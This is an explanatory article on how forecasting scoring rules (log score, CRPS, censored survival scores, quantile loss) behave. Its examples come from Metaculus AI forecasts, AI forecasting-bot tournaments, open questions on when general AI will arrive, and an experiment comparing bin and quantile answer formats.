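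The narrow forecaster was certain that the score would reach 22, and it did not. The log score heavily penalizes such misplaced certainty. Forecasters on Metaculus usually draw curves that slope off gradually, so the contrast is seldom this stark.

Peter Mühlbacher, then a research scientist at Metaculus, discussed the choice in 2023 in the comments on an analysis of AI forecasts by Metaculus. He thought local rules such as the log score have more appealing theoretical properties but probably add noise in practice. He found them more intuitive, though most forecasters seemed to disagree.

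### How the range changes the score

Metaculus's Baseline score compares each forecast with a flat curve over the question's range, which represents having no information. The score therefore depends on how wide the question writer made the range. If a forecaster's density at the outcome is p per percentage point and the range is W points wide, the log score relative to the flat curve is ln(pW). Doubling W adds ln 2, about 0.69, even if the forecast stays the same.

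The CRPS has the same problem once an analyst rescales every range to a length of 1, as Metaculus did in its 2023 analysis to average scores across questions in different units. The table gives both scores for Ruth's forecast and for the flat curve if the result is 21.25%, with probability spread evenly within each of her bins.

| Range | Ruth's log score | Flat curve's log score | Ruth's CRPS | Flat curve's CRPS |
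|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.079 | 0.089 |
| 0 to 100 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.041 | 0.166 |

Ruth's CRPS is barely better than the flat curve's on the shorter range but four times as good on the longer one. The improvement comes entirely from extending the flat curve to cover scores between 50 and 100, which Ruth already thought unlikely.

These differences are large compared with real scores. The worst possible Baseline score on a continuous question is −230, or 50 × ln 0.01, so one unit of log score equals about 50 points, and doubling the range changes the score by about 35. As of November 2023, the average Baseline score on continuous questions was 13 and the median was 14.

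Comparing two forecasters on the same question avoids this problem because both scores include ln W, which cancels when Metaculus subtracts one from the other. Its Peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the question, is therefore a safer guide to skill.

### AI forecasts from 2019 to 2023

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus, with prize money for the forecasters. The questions had horizons ranging from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. They fell into four groups: the best results on machine-learning benchmarks, computing power, the number of papers in various AI subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

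Prieto checked the direction of the errors by looking up the cumulative probability that each forecast had given to the true value. He reversed the questions on which a lower number meant faster progress. If forecasts have no bias, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Across all 69 questions, he could not rule out an even spread. But benchmark results came in higher than forecast, while computing power and paper counts came in lower. Economic indicators were also slightly lower than forecast, though chance could explain the difference. These opposite errors cancelled out when Prieto pooled the groups.

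Forecasts that were too optimistic tended to miss by a lot. When progress fell short of the median forecast, the result landed below the 10% quantile more often than between the 10% and 50% quantiles. With well-calibrated forecasts, it should land below the 10% quantile only a quarter as often as between the 10% and 50% quantiles. Prieto looked for near misses, such as a paper that broke a record the day before the question resolved, and found none among the biggest surprises.

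Prieto doubted that this pattern was enough evidence to conclude that AI was advancing quickly on tests while its effects elsewhere lagged behind. The computing questions were largely about the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most questions also came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

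Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate that gives more weight to forecasters with good records and pushes the combined forecast towards the extremes. Its average log score when the questions closed was 0.701, compared with an average of 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on the site. About 70% of its forecasts beat a flat curve, which represents knowing nothing about the answer. Neither the time left until the result nor the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100, made a measurable difference.

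Prieto suggested that the tournament's questions might have been harder, or that they had attracted less careful work. The width of the question ranges could also explain the gap between the tournament's 0.701 and the site's 2.17. Assuming the scores use natural logarithms, a gap of this size would appear if the site's typical range were 4.3 times as wide, relative to the forecasts, as the tournament's. The tournament's average is almost exactly ln 2, so halving every range, with the same forecasts and no results falling outside, would have reduced it to almost zero.

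Another series from late 2019 and early 2020, with a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.766 on its 11 resolved continuous questions. We can't say that those forecasters were more skilled without knowing the questions' ranges.

### When a score hides the direction of errors

Nane and Cooke found a related blind spot in a version of the CRPS. They used 6,761 forecasts from 49 studies, in which 526 experts had given their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for quantities in their own fields whose true values are known. Some of those quantities were in metres and others in micrograms, so averaging their CRPS values would have made little sense. Nane and Cooke therefore replaced each result with v, the cumulative probability that the expert had given to it, which is also the number Prieto used. For a single forecast, the score becomes

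v² − v + 1/3

This equals 0.093 when v is 0.4 or 0.6. An expert whose results always fall above the median can therefore get the same total as one whose results fall equally often on both sides. Nane and Cooke call the first pattern location bias and measure it as the gap between 50% and the share of results above the expert's medians.

They then compared two tests of how well the experts' forecasts matched reality. One used the rescaled CRPS, and the other came from the Classical Model, an established method for weighting experts that counts how many results fall between adjacent quantiles. Across all 526 experts, the average on a log scale was −2.76 for the CRPS test and −3.47 for the Classical Model, where higher means better agreement with reality. For the 70 experts without location bias, the averages were −2.50 and −2.68. The CRPS test was more lenient, but the gap was about three quarters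 smaller among these experts, who had none of the location bias that the test overlooks.

In Prieto's tournament, the rescaled score would have been the same for a benchmark result at the 90% quantile and a computing result at the 10% quantile, so it would not have shown readers that the two errors went in opposite directions.

The finding does not carry over to the ordinary CRPS. Nane and Cooke acknowledge that, unlike the ordinary CRPS, their rescaled version is not proper. The ordinary CRPS does penalise forecasts that are too low, but it can give different faults the same penalty. Suppose a result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A forecast that matches this distribution has an expected CRPS of 0.167. The expected CRPS is 0.197 both for a forecast that covers only 0 to 0.7 and for one that covers only 0.3 to 0.7, which is centred correctly but far too narrow. The log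 score, with Metaculus's floor, gives these two forecasts different expected scores, about −1.13 and −2.40.

### The 2023 comparison with a flat curve

In 2023, Metaculus published an analysis of its AI forecasts in response to a critic who had called them "near chance". It covered 88 resolved continuous questions about AI, with 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 people. The Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, had an average CRPS of 0.096, compared with 0.103 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.172 for a flat curve. When Metaculus resampled the questions to see how much luck could matter, the aggregates did as badly as the flat curve less than 0.1% of the time.

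Metaculus also concluded that its forecasters had done considerably better on continuous questions than on yes-or-no questions, where the community's Brier score was 0.207 and a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. That comparison is less reliable because, on a range of length 1, the CRPS is the average Brier score over every possible threshold, and many thresholds are easy, such as whether a leading model will score above 1% on an established benchmark. A wider range adds more easy thresholds and lowers the average.

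Under Nane and Cooke's formula, the flat curve's CRPS is 0.083 if the result lands in the middle of the range, 0.333 if it lands at either end, and 0.167 on average if results are equally likely to land anywhere. The observed 0.172 is close to that average, so the results seem to have been scattered across the ranges, although a mixture of central and extreme results could produce the same figure. The community's 0.096 is well below the flat curve's score, which is good evidence that forecasters knew more than the question writers had built into the ranges.

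The community's advantage over the Metaculus Prediction was small by CRPS but much larger by log score, where the platform's track record page showed 0.969 for the community and 0.842 for the Metaculus Prediction. Mühlbacher corrected a commenter who had taken the lower log score as the better one. He attributed the difference between the two rules mainly to overconfidence, which the log score penalizes more than the CRPS does. On the AI questions with the worst scores, the community was already overconfident, and the Metaculus Prediction had pushed those forecasts further towards the extremes.

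### Numeric questions for AI forecasters

The newer published results come from Metaculus's tournaments for bots, programs that use language models to research and answer forecasting questions. Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten "Pros", people it selects for their forecasting records. The tournaments began in 2024 with only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus added numeric questions in the first quarter of 2025, and they made up 21% of that tournament's 424 questions. A similar share were multiple-choice.

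The head-to-head score is based on the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' forecasts for the actual outcome. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Both teams forecast over the same range, so its width cancels out.

| Tournament | Yes-or-no | Multiple-choice | Numeric | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | −9.8 | −37.5 | −8.7 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −14.8 | −32.9 | −23.2 | −20.0 |
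| Spring 2026 | −2.5 | −5.0 | +3.5 | −1.25 |

A simple template bot that Metaculus had built, running on OpenAI's o1 model, came first in the tournament for the first quarter of 2025, but four competitors beat it when only yes-or-no questions were counted. In *Announcing the Winners of the Q1 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025), Metaculus took this as a sign that competitors had found the new numeric and multiple-choice questions difficult.

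The later breakdown in *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) suggests that numeric questions were less responsible for the bot team's deficit. Multiple-choice questions account for more than half of it, and the 20 numeric questions for only slightly more than a tenth. In the second quarter, the numeric score fell to −23.2, worse than the score on yes-or-no questions.

Some of the difficulty came from the ends of the range. One bot maker told Wilson and Bash that a bug had left too little probability outside the range on questions with open ends, and that "this cost us a lot". Under the scoring rule, a bot that put 0.1% above the range scores ln 0.001 = −6.9 if the result lands there, while one that put 10% there scores −2.3. Another entrant, whose bot had done badly on numeric questions, advised others to handle them completely separately from yes-or-no questions.

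In the second quarter, Metaculus made a related mistake with its own bots. It reported that their prompt did not mention the upper and lower bounds of the range, and that some bots, especially those on weaker models, put nearly all their probability outside it. To avoid extremely bad scores, the software rejected any forecast with almost no probability inside the range, as the website does for human forecasters. As a result, the bots' worst numeric forecasts did not lower their scores, and the −23.2 may overstate how well they did. Three of the ten bots on the team that quarter were Metaculus's own.

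For numeric questions, Metaculus averages the members' curves, which gave the team some protection against bad forecasts. If one bot out of ten has a density of 5 at the outcome and the other nine have almost none, the team's density there is still about 0.5. The team's log score is then ln 10, or about 2.3, lower than that bot's would have been alone, but far higher than the other nine bots' scores would have been.

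By spring 2026 the bots were 3.5 points ahead on numeric questions. Metaculus had by then updated its prompt to handle the bounds better, but that can explain little of the change, because outsiders had developed the leading bots and none of Metaculus's own finished in the tournament's top ten that season. The winner, GreeneiBot2, builds a CDF from quantiles, adds spikes at particular values it rates as likely, and checks the result against the platform's rules before submitting it.

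The numeric scores come from about 20 questions each, and Metaculus warns readers not to give them much credence. It reported no confidence interval for them because the sample was small and the scores failed a test for normality, which the usual calculation assumes. The evidence for improvement across all questions is stronger. The bot team's score rose from −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026, and the two confidence intervals do not come close to overlapping.

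The gap was smaller still in the summer 2026 tournament. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, far too small a margin to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four individual Pros still beat every individual bot. Combining more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the Pros.

How well either side forecasts AI itself is less clear. Both tournaments cover AI along with politics, economics, health, sport and many other subjects. The spring report gives scores by question type, not by subject, so they can't show whether the 2023 finding, that forecasts about AI beat a flat curve but did worse than the site's average, still holds.

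## Date questions about general AI whose date has not arrived

All the scores discussed so far need a known result. Metaculus also has forecasters draw curves over dates, and two of its most popular AI questions are about when the first "weakly general" and the first "general" AI system will appear. Those results may be years or decades away. Neither question had resolved by the middle of 2026, and the general one was still open in November.

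### Two questions that stay open until 2200

The user Anthony posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020. To qualify, a single system has to do several things that a typical college-educated person finds easy. It must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation, and score at least 90% at interpreting ambiguous pronouns that require common sense. It must also solve the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from a picture and without explicit training, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. According to a summary by The Decoder, a news site about AI, the system must also be able to explain how it works.

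*When will the first general AI system be devised* followed in August 2020, with tasks that at least some humans can do. The first is a two-hour adversarial Turing test, which includes images and audio as well as text, according to Manifold's copy of the rule in a question of the same name. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions and do well on tests of academic knowledge and programming.

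A single system has to meet every criterion, so either question could stay open long after AI had passed most of the tests, just because nobody had run the rest on the same system.

The range for the question on weakly general AI runs from March 2020 to 2200, and the range for the question on general AI ends on 25 December 2199. Both ranges are open at the upper end. In 2025 the crowd put 1.5% of its probability for weakly general AI after 2200, and in an early listing it put 1.7% of its probability for general AI after the end of the range. The table shows the median and, in brackets, the 25% and 75% quantiles.

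| Listing | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before late October 2025 | 2 May 2027 (28 Dec 2025 to 9 May 2030) | 4 Apr 2030 (10 Oct 2026 to 18 Apr 2038) |
| Late October 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | June 2033 (13 Oct 2028 to June 2045) |
| Mid-2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (23 Sep 2026 to 1 Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (26 Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) |
| November 2026 | | 15 Apr 2030 |

The median for the weak question had moved much further before that. When The Decoder reported a median of January 2026, the median had been October 2042 a year earlier and about 2050 in early 2020. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, found that all five expert groups it compared had also shortened their estimates in recent years.

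### The log score of "not yet"

Statisticians call an observation right-censored when they know only that the event had not happened by a certain date. The term comes from survival analysis, the study of the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure. If a patient is alive when a study ends, the patient's time of death is right-censored. The arrival date of general AI is right-censored in the same way until general AI arrives.

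A forecast can still be scored on that day. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, set out a simple principle: censor the forecast in the same way as the outcome, then apply an ordinary scoring rule. The probabilities for dates up to the scoring date stay as they are, and all the later probability goes into a single outcome, "not yet". If f is the forecast's density, F its CDF and c the scoring date, the log score is

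ln f(t) if the event happened on date t, no later than c

ln(1 − F(c)) if it has not happened by c

The score is proper because the dates up to c and "not yet" together cover every possibility. If the forecaster's true beliefs are p and P, reporting f and F instead lowers the expected score by

∫ p(t) ln(p(t)/f(t)) dt + (1 − P(c)) ln[(1 − P(c))/(1 − F(c))]

with the integral running up to c. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only if the forecast matches the belief up to c. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that the score stays proper when c varies at random, provided that c carries no information about when the event will happen.

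Suppose that at the start of 2026 Helen gives general AI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of the year, and Victor gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, Helen's log score is ln 0.70 = −0.36 and Victor's is ln 0.95 = −0.05. Victor's score is better, but it is only weak evidence that his forecast was better. He gave the outcome 1.36 times the probability Helen did, and it had a 70% chance of happening even if her forecast was right.

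The scores add up over the years because the probability that general AI has not arrived by the end of 2027 is the probability that it has not arrived by the end of 2026, times the probability that it then does not arrive during 2027. Suppose that, for each year that begins without general AI, Helen gives a 30% chance that it arrives that year and Victor gives 5%. The table treats each year as a single bin.

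| What has happened | Helen | Victor |
|---|---|---|
| No general AI after one year | −0.36 | −0.05 |
| No general AI after five years | −1.78 | −0.26 |
| General AI arrives in the fifth year | −2.63 | −3.20 |

Helen's score falls further behind Victor's with each year that general AI does not arrive, but she would overtake him if it arrived in any of the first six years. Until it arrives, the best possible score, zero, goes to anyone who gave no probability to its arrival in the years so far, including someone who expected it in 2190.

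This one-sidedness affects the real forecasts too. One crowd gave weakly general AI a 50% chance of arriving by January 2026. It had not arrived by the end of that month, so the crowd's score was about ln 0.50 = −0.69. The crowd of early 2020, whose median was around 2050, scored better. But if a system qualifies in 2027, where the median now lies, the 2020 crowd will probably have been much further off.

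The earliest forecast of general AI in the table above gave a 25% chance to dates before 10 October 2026, so it scored ln 0.75 = −0.29 on that day. The forecast of October 2025 scored better, because it didn't reach 25% until October 2028. If the only news had been that general AI hadn't arrived yet, the earlier forecast's median should have moved to its old 62.5% quantile, somewhere between April 2030 and April 2038. Instead, the November 2026 median was only eleven days later than the original one, and more than three years earlier than the median of October 2025. The censored score can show which of the two older forecasts gave too much probability to the months before October 2026, but not whether 2030 or 2033 is the better guess.

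Metaculus scores a question only after it resolves, and averages the score over the question's planned life, which is 180 years for the weak question. If that question resolved on the median date forecast as of mid-2026, about 172 of those years would count as zeros. A forecaster who had kept a Baseline score of 100 since the question opened would finish with about 4.

### A CRPS that stops at the present

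The same principle gives a version of the CRPS. Instead of integrating the squared gaps over all dates, the scorer stops at the scoring date:

∫ (F(s) − O(s))² ds, from the opening date to c

If the event has not happened, O is zero throughout and the score is the area under F². Lower scores are better. If Helen spread her 30% evenly over 2026, she gets 0.03 years, or 11 days, and Victor gets about a third of a day. If a system had qualified at midyear, Helen would have scored 111 days and Victor 169.

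Survival researchers have often used a different version, the survival-CRPS, in which the integral stops at c if the event has not happened but covers all later dates if it has. Rindt and colleagues show that this version is not proper. When c is a fixed date, forecasters minimise their expected penalty by raising F to 100% at c, whatever they believe about later years.

For example, suppose Helen believes that the 70% she has left for after 2026 is spread evenly over the following 20 years. Her honest forecast has an expected survival-CRPS of 1.10 years, of which 0.98 comes from the years after 2026. Those years count against her only if general AI arrives in 2026. If she instead reports that general AI is certain to arrive on New Year's Day 2027 if it does not arrive in 2026, she removes that part and her expected penalty falls to 0.12. With the version that stops at c for everyone, both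 reports get 0.12, so she gains nothing by misreporting.

Rindt and colleagues also built an example with a random scoring date. The true distribution had a survival-CRPS of 3.88 and a false one had 1.65. Lower is better, so survival-CRPS ranked the false one first. The censored log score, where higher is better, ranked them correctly, at −0.51 for the true distribution and −0.63 for the false one.

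### Unequal follow-up and the Brier score

The survival version of the Brier score has a different weakness. It measures how good the forecast was for one chosen date, such as the end of 2030. If follow-up on a case ended before that date without an event, the outcome at that date is unknown, so the scorer drops the case and gives the remaining cases extra weight to compensate. The weights are usually based on how quickly cases drop out overall.

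That works only if every kind of case is equally likely to drop out. A site might have a hundred questions about AI milestones, half of which close at the end of 2028 while the rest run past 2030. For the half that close early, the only answers known for 2030 are for milestones reached by the end of 2028, and those are all "yes". Anyone who gives 100% to all of these questions therefore gets a perfect score on them. No weighting can fix this, because nobody followed any of these questions as far as 2030. The organisers would have to score them at the end of 2028 instead.

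In the less extreme example of Rindt and colleagues, where dropping out depended on the type of case, a false distribution got a Brier score of 0.204 at the chosen date, against 0.220 for the true one (lower is better). The false distribution was still slightly ahead, at 0.031 against 0.032, on the "integrated" Brier score, which averages over many dates. They attribute the problem to the weights, which are hard to estimate, rather than to the squared error, since the score is proper when the weights are right.

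Jonkers and colleagues tested how much the source of the weights matters by comparing the true forecast with four false ones in four simulated patterns of censoring. Their own scores, which never take weights from the forecast under evaluation, put the true forecast first every time. They also tested scores that Yanagisawa proposed in 2023, using weights calculated from each competing forecast. Yanagisawa's log score put the true forecast second in three of the four patterns. In the fourth pattern, where the false forecasts were designed to exploit weights calculated this way, the ranked probability score and both versions of the Brier score put the true forecast last. With the correct weights, Yanagisawa's scores also ranked it first.

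Scoring the Metaculus questions is easier than a medical researcher's task, because every forecast has the same scoring date and no weights are needed. But the date has to be fixed in advance. If an organiser publishes a ranking whenever there is exciting news about AI, the scoring dates depend on how close general AI seems to be, and the proof no longer applies.

A correct score up to the present can still favour a forecast that is worse overall. In another simulation, Jonkers and colleagues trained one model on censored data and another on the complete event times, with ten events per case. The model trained on censored data scored better on the observed period (1.34 against 1.61, where lower is better) but much worse on the complete times (14.3 against 10.0). They warn that any conclusion about the unobserved period is extrapolation, so two years of follow-up can't test a five-year risk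 without further assumptions.

### "After 2100 or never"

The last bin of a date question hides similar differences, and here waiting may not reveal them. Suppose Clara and Otto both put 20% in a last bin labeled "after 2100 or never". Clara thinks that if general AI has not arrived by 2100, it will almost certainly arrive within the following few decades. Otto thinks that in that case it never will. If their other bins also match, they will get the same score under every rule, even if a system qualifies in 2130.

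A separate bin for "never" would record the disagreement and let a scorer credit Clara in 2130. But no scoring date can confirm "never". On any day, it shares the outcome "not yet" with all later dates, so a forecaster who believes in it can only fall behind other forecasters if the event happens, or slowly gain on them while it doesn't.

The CRPS also handles open-ended dates poorly. If a forecaster gives "never" a probability of 20%, the cumulative curve levels off at 80%, so the squared gap between the curve and 100% is at least 0.04 for every year on the scale after the event. With an arrival in 2030, that adds at least 2.8 years to the penalty if the scale ends in 2100 and at least 6.8 years if it ends in 2200. On a scale with no end, the penalty is infinite. The log score avoids this because it is local.

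The mean has the same problem, as it did with Foretell's open-ended bins. The Metaculus crowd put 1.7% of its probability after 2199. Moving that 1.7% a thousand years later would raise the mean arrival date by 17 years and leave the median unchanged. If any of it is probability that general AI never arrives, the mean is not finite. Manifold's copy of the general question shows a mean, 2036.4, while Metaculus shows the median and quartiles.

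Some questions measure time from the arrival of general AI, so they may never be answered if it never arrives. In the mid-2026 list, Metaculus forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI, with quartiles of 8 and 117 months. On another question, 168 people gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence).

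One question in the list, on when a Manhattan or Apollo project toward AGI will be launched, has "if ever" in its title. Its median is 19 February 2028 and its 75% quantile is July 2033. The crowd therefore gave "never" at most a 25% chance, but these figures don't show whether it gave 20% or almost nothing.

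## An experiment that asked the same questions in bins and in quantiles

Good Judgment Open asks for bins and Metaculus asks for curves, but the sites also have different questions and forecasters, so we can't tell from their records how much the format matters. To find out, researchers have to ask people the same questions in both formats.

Psychologists have compared the two formats for decades, with mixed results. The comparisons that van Lenthe (1993) reviewed in *A blueprint of ELI* contradicted one another. Quantile questions were then the usual method for continuous quantities, but they were known to produce distributions that were far too narrow. A 98% range should miss the true value 2% of the time, but studies often found miss rates as high as 30% or 40%. Later, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, found a slight but consistent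 advantage for fixing the values and asking for the probabilities. People gave more accurate and precise answers and contradicted themselves less often. The method was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

Budescu also worked on a newer experiment, in which quantiles did better on a different measure. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared how well the two formats distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. They presented the results at a conference in 2024 and later revised the paper.

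### The design

The team recruited 1,147 people online, aged 17 to 84, and asked them about quantities such as exchange rates and inflation. One question was about the closing value of the US dollar in Russian rubles on 31 May 2024. The bin form offered five ranges (below 80, 80–85, 85–90, 90–95, and 95 or more) and required the probabilities to add up to 100. The quantile form listed five probabilities (5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%) and, for each, asked for the value that the dollar had that chance of closing at or below.

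The project ran seven weekly surveys, five of which asked for forecasts, with the questions grouped in sets of six. In the first forecasting survey, each person answered one set in bins and another in quantiles. In the last forecasting survey, they answered the same two sets with the formats swapped. The three forecasting surveys in between covered the other sets. The answers became known about a month after the project's last survey.

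The conference poster lists 30 questions in five sets, while the revised abstract of *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* gives 36. A sixth set probably accounts for the difference. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, a talk by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues on the same project, lists sets A to E and a set X, but counts only 32 questions in total. The reliability figures below come from the poster and cover sets A to E. The revised abstract reports the same pattern.

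### The quantile loss

Zhu and colleagues scored the bin forecasts with the ordinal Brier score, Good Judgment's ordered rule, and the quantile forecasts with the S-score. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes the S-score as a strictly proper rule based on the distance between each quantile and the outcome, with larger penalties when the outcome is extreme relative to the quantiles.

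Rules of this kind are built from the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. If a forecaster gives the value q for the quantile at level τ (0.95 for the 95% quantile), and the outcome is y, the loss is

τ × (y − q) if the outcome is at or above q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below q

Suppose Marta answers the ruble question with 84, 88, 91, 94 and 99. If the dollar closes at 105, her 95% quantile is 6 rubles too low and her penalty for it is 0.95 × 6 = 5.7. If the dollar closes at 93, the quantile is 6 rubles too high and the penalty is only 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. The penalty per ruble is 19 times as large when the quantile is too low, so she does best to report the value she thinks is 19 times as likely to be above the outcome as below it, which is her true 95% quantile.

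The general proof takes one step. Let F be the forecaster's true CDF, and suppose she raises q by a tiny amount. With probability F(q) the outcome is below q, and her loss grows by 1 − τ per unit. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome is above q, and her loss shrinks by τ per unit. The expected change per unit is therefore

(1 − τ) × F(q) − τ × (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

Raising q lowers her expected loss while F(q) is less than τ and increases it once F(q) is greater than τ. The loss is therefore smallest where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile. Each loss depends on only one answer, so the sum of the losses for several quantiles is also a proper scoring rule.

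Averaging the loss over every level from 0 to 1 gives half the CRPS. To see why, take a value x above the outcome. Every quantile that lies beyond x has to cross it on the way back to the outcome, and these are the quantiles with levels above F(x). Each of them pays 1 − τ for that unit of distance. Adding up 1 − τ over all levels from F(x) to 1 gives (1 − F(x))²/2. For a value x below the outcome, the quantiles that lie below it have levels up to F(x) and pay τ each, which adds up to F(x)²/2. These are exactly half the squared gaps in the CRPS, so

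average quantile loss = ½ ∫ (F(x) − O(x))² dx

where O(x) is 0 below the outcome and 1 above it, as before. The S-score is therefore close kin to the CRPS, just as the ordinal Brier score is to the RPS. With only five quantiles, the match is rough. The flat forecast over 0 to 100 that scored a CRPS of 16.6 for an outcome of 21.25 gets 14.1 if we double its average loss over these five levels.

### How consistent the scores were

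Zhu and colleagues first checked whether people who did well on one question in a set also tended to do well on the others. The usual measure of this is Cronbach's alpha, which is near 0 when scores on different questions are unrelated and approaches 1 when people rank in the same order on every question.

| Question set | Bins, first survey | Bins, last survey | Quantiles, first survey | Quantiles, last survey |
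|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .06 | .11 | .66 | .73 |
| B | .45 | .55 | .54 | .68 |
| C | .50 | .53 | .60 | .66 |
| D | .25 | .20 | .71 | .66 |
| E | .42 | .56 | .66 | .76 |

Quantiles did better in all ten comparisons, though the gap was modest on sets B and C. A standard formula gives the number of similar questions needed to reach an alpha of .70, a common minimum for a usable test. Based on set A's figures in the first survey, quantiles would need eight questions and bins about 220. Based on set E, which was more typical, bins would need about 20.

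People's relative accuracy was also more consistent over time with quantiles than with bins. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last surveys was .58 for quantiles and .26 for bins. The researchers had swapped the formats, so a person's two scores in the same format came from different questions. Remembering an earlier answer therefore can't explain these correlations.

The team then used people's accuracy in the three middle surveys to predict their accuracy in the first and last, a split that Setti and colleagues report was preregistered. Accuracy in the middle surveys explained 17% of the differences between people in the other two for bins and 66% for quantiles. An organiser who used bins to choose the best forecasters from those three surveys would have learned little about who would do well in the other two.

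### Why bins hid differences in skill

To find out where the gap came from, Zhu and colleagues simulated forecasters with preset skill levels and scored them in both formats. Quantile scores recovered those skill levels with fewer questions than bin scores did, because of two quirks in the bin scores.

When the outcome was close to what people would expect, the bin scores differed little between forecasters. Suppose the dollar closes at 92. One forecaster gives a 5% quantile of 91.6 and a 95% quantile of 92.4, and another gives 90.5 and 94.5. The first forecast is far more precise, but both put at least 90% on the 90–95 bin and get an ordinal Brier score of almost zero.

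When the outcome was extreme, only poor forecasters could get a perfect score, by putting 100% on the end bin. Suppose Simon is sure the dollar will soar. On the bin form he puts 100% on "95 or more", and on the quantile form he writes 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170. Marta's quantiles imply about 1%, 9%, 32%, 37% and 21% on the five bins. The table shows Simon's and Marta's scores. The quantile score is the plain average of the five losses, and lower is better in every column.

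| Dollar closes at | Marta, bins | Simon, bins | Marta, quantiles | Simon, quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 24.4 |
| 96 | 0.41 | 0 | 1.35 | 22.4 |
| 105 | 0.41 | 0 | 5.25 | 17.9 |

When the dollar closes at 96, Simon gets a perfect score on the bin form and ranks first, although he thought it had a 95% chance of closing above 130. The quantile form records how far above 95 he expected it to close, and Marta scores better than he does on that form in every row.

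Sets A and D had the lowest alphas for bins in both surveys. Different people answered them in bins each time, so the low alphas probably came from the questions themselves, such as where the outcomes fell relative to the bin edges.

The experiment used a different scoring rule for each format, so the reliability gap reflects both how people answered and how the researchers scored the answers. Converting the quantile answers into bin probabilities and scoring those would separate the two effects. The simulation suggests that much of the gap would remain, because quantiles still did better there even though the simulated forecasters had no trouble understanding either format.

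### Reversed and bell-shaped answers

Real respondents had trouble with the quantile form. The five answers should rise from the 5% level to the 95% level, but some people gave them in reverse order, with the highest value beside 5%. Others gave answers that rose to a peak in the middle and fell again, as if the boxes were bins and they had been asked how likely each one was. According to the revised abstract, errors and signs of confusion were more common with quantiles than with bins.

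These mistakes make scores much worse. If the dollar closes at 92, Marta's score is 0.55. If she had entered the same five numbers in reverse order, it would be 3.85. A respondent who misread the boxes and typed 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 would score 36.

A person who misreads the form in the same way every week will get a terrible score every week, which raises both measures of reliability, the alpha and the correlation between surveys. The quantile form's consistent scores may therefore partly reflect whether people understand quantiles. The poster's results fit this reading to some extent, since people who scored well in the middle surveys clustered at the accurate end in the other two, while less accurate people were spread out.

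Separate tests of reasoning give some evidence that the S-score measures more than that. Merkle and colleagues gave 1,194 people from the same project a set of cognitive tests of skills such as recognising patterns and updating on evidence. The correlation between test results and S-scores was about −.67, with the negative sign meaning that people who did better on the tests tended to make more accurate forecasts. But several of the tests measure numeracy, and numerate people are also less likely to misread a quantile form, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the S-score reflects forecasting skill.

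Software can catch reversed answers by rejecting any list of numbers that doesn't increase, as bin forms already reject totals other than 100. This would remove the worst scores, but someone who doesn't know what a 25% quantile is could still enter five increasing numbers that don't reflect any belief. Zhu and colleagues recommend quantiles, especially for finding talented forecasters, but say the form needs work.

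### Ranking people and forecasting well

The project uses quantile questions mainly to select forecasters. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined forecasting questions and cognitive tests into a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters identified in earlier tournaments.

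Most surveys about AI publish a group's median or average instead of ranking individuals, and a format that ranks people reliably does not necessarily give a better group forecast. If individual errors are mostly random, each person's score is a poor measure of their skill, but the errors cancel out and the group's average can still be very good. If everyone shares the same wrong belief, the group forecast can be bad even when the format is reliable. Zhu and colleagues compared how consistently the formats scored individuals, so their results don't show whether the crowd's forecast was closer to the truth in bins or in quantiles.

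Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, tested group accuracy, though in a laboratory task where they knew the right answer because they controlled the information people saw. People who built a whole distribution on a graphical display were more accurate, individually and as a group, than people who answered direct questions about the mean, quantiles and ranges. So asking for quantiles directly may not be the best way to get an accurate aggregate from a survey.

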